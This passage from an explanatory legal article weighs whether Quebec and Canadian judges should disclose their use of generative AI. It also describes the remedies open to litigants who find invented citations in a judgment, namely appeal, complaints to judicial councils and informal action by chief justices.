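All these arguments depend on someone noticing a problem. The guidelines do not require judges to disclose any use of AI, and Lee objects that a losing party therefore cannot know how the judge produced the reasons. In her view, the only reliable sign of AI use is a citation that does not check out, so lawyers have to detect it. She wants the court to add a disclaimer whenever a judge used AI, so that lawyers know when to check citations closely.

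The Canadian Judicial Council takes the opposite position in its October 2026 edition. Vernier quotes the Council as saying that a judge's individual use of AI generally does not require disclosure. The Council instead expects courts to be transparent about the AI systems they deploy.

Quebec's chief judges mention disclosure only in the last step of the optional Annex A, where they ask whether the planned use of AI would withstand scrutiny if it were disclosed. A judge could answer yes and never tell the parties about the use.

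#### What disclosure would add

False citations reveal only careless use of AI. If a judge let a chatbot assess the witnesses and then cited real cases, or none, the parties would see nothing unusual, even though this is a more serious breach of the guidelines than a wrong footnote. A judge who looked up every citation before signing would remove the only sign of AI use that Lee considers reliable, even if the chatbot had written the entire analysis.

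Whether anyone finds fake citations in a judgment also depends on the parties' means. Osman and its association had lawyers and a large claim, so it was worthwhile to trace every reference in the award. A tenant who lost a small claim without a lawyer would be much less likely to do this. Nobody routinely checks judgments after their release, so fake citations in them can go unnoticed, as some in litigants' filings do.

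Equal treatment is another argument for judges disclosing their use of AI. The Federal Court and Quebec's labour tribunal require people to declare AI-generated content in their documents so that readers know what to check, and a litigant reading a judgment has at least as much at stake as the readers of those documents.

Disclosing how software works can also protect decision-makers. Santé Québec had cited two Federal Court rulings that rejected challenges to immigration decisions in which officers used a program called Chinook. The Cour supérieure du Québec distinguished those rulings because the evidence showed that an officer, not the software, had made each decision. The immigration department had also published a description of Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays information from the file and does not use AI. Such a description lets a court see what the tool did without asking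 the officer to recount their full reasoning.

#### What disclosure could cost

The main argument against disclosure is based on the secrecy of deliberations. Judges do not announce which clerk helped them, what books they consulted or how many times they changed their minds. If a judgment disclosed the use of AI, the losing party would want to know the judge's prompts and the software's output. These could reveal doubts and abandoned ideas, which litigants could use as grounds for appeal. Judges who feared this might avoid even harmless uses of AI or, worse, stop recording how they worked.

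A notice could also give the reader very little useful information. The guidelines' definition of generative AI includes some translation and transcription tools, so if judges had to disclose every use, they might have to report that software had translated a letter about the hearing date. If most judgments included the same notice, lawyers would soon ignore it. They should be checking important citations anyway, since a false one can also come from a brief.

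The secrecy argument is convincing for prompts and drafts, but much less so for the fact that a judge used an AI tool. Saying that "the judge used AI to summarize the contract and checked the summary against the original" doesn't reveal which side the judge favoured. The Court of Appeal's explanation of secrecy in arbitration also supports a narrower reading. If secrecy is meant to ensure that a decision reflects only the opinion of the people appointed to make it, it is a poor reason to hide the possibility that something else shaped the decision.

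Lee's proposal has a different weakness. It would require a judge who let a chatbot write the reasons, against the guidelines, to admit it in the judgment, and few would. The judges most likely to comply would be those who had used AI for a permitted task and checked the result, and their litigants have the least to worry about. A duty to disclose would rarely expose the others, but it would still have some force against them, because a false declaration would be much clearer misconduct than ignoring a recommendation.

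A narrow duty to disclose AI use would probably be better than a universal disclaimer or silence. The guidelines let a judge base the factual background of a judgment on an AI summary. If the judge disclosed this in a short note, the parties would know to look for missing facts, which they are well placed to spot because they know the evidence. The duty could exclude private notes, translated letters and the judge's prompts.

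The Council expects transparency about AI systems that a court deploys, but it generally does not expect judges to disclose AI they individually choose to use. This gap matters particularly in Quebec, where none of the four courts had deployed a system as of mid-September, so any AI a judge uses is likely to be an individual choice.

Courts could also make false citations easier to find without mentioning AI. David Masuhara, the judge in *Zhang v. Chen*, told National Magazine that he asks lawyers for the full decisions they rely on, not just names and citations, because producing the full text helps verify them. A court could likewise link each citation in its own judgments to the decision cited. A dead link would show a litigant which citation to check without disclosing anything about the judge's deliberations. Links would not reveal AI-written analysis that cites real decisions.

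### If a judge ignores the guidelines

The guidelines set no sanction, because they are recommendations. A judge who risked a fine for a faulty judgment might start to decide cases with that risk in mind, which would threaten judicial independence. Litigants in Quebec who had to pay for citing fictitious cases might still find the difference unfair, and other people bear the consequences of a judge's mistake. If the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial in the fraud case, the plaintiffs could lose a judgment worth more than 120 million dollars over citations they may have had nothing to do with.

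A litigant who suspects a breach can appeal, where the law allows it. Ignoring the guidelines is not a ground of appeal by itself, so the litigant has to connect the breach to a legal error, an unfair procedure or a failure to decide independently. The guidelines can still help the litigant as a published standard, especially since the chief justice of the Court of Appeal signed them. They are of limited use in the fraud case because they came out months after the disputed judgment, although the judge's duty to cite real law is much older.

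A litigant cannot appeal a small claims judgment in Quebec, and can ask the Superior Court to review it only on narrow grounds, such as a lack of jurisdiction or a serious breach of fair procedure. A small claims litigant who found an invented case in a judgment would therefore have less recourse than the defendants in the fraud case, and would probably have no lawyer to explain the options.

The other route is to complain about the judge's conduct to the Canadian Judicial Council or the Conseil de la magistrature du Québec, depending on the court. Under the federal Judges Act, the Council can reprimand a judge or require further training, and the most serious cases can lead to a recommendation for removal. The Conseil can reprimand a judge or recommend a process that may end in removal. Neither body can change the judgment, so a litigant who wants a different result still has to appeal.

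These bodies generally leave ordinary legal mistakes to the appeal courts. Overlooking one invented citation would probably not amount to misconduct. A complaint would be stronger if a judge had let software decide the case, put a sealed document into a commercial chatbot, or lied when the chief justice asked what had happened. Evidence is again hard to get, because a complainant usually has only the judgment. The investigators can ask the judge for an explanation, and Annex A's optional record could help a judge who had done the work personally.

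Less formal steps are possible too. Asked about the fraud case, Masuhara said the court's leadership, including its chief justice, would normally deal with such a matter. The Superior Court's chief justice is Marie-Anne Paquette. A chief justice can speak to the judge and arrange training without waiting for a complaint, but cannot rewrite the judgment. These conversations usually stay private, so the parties might never learn whether one took place.
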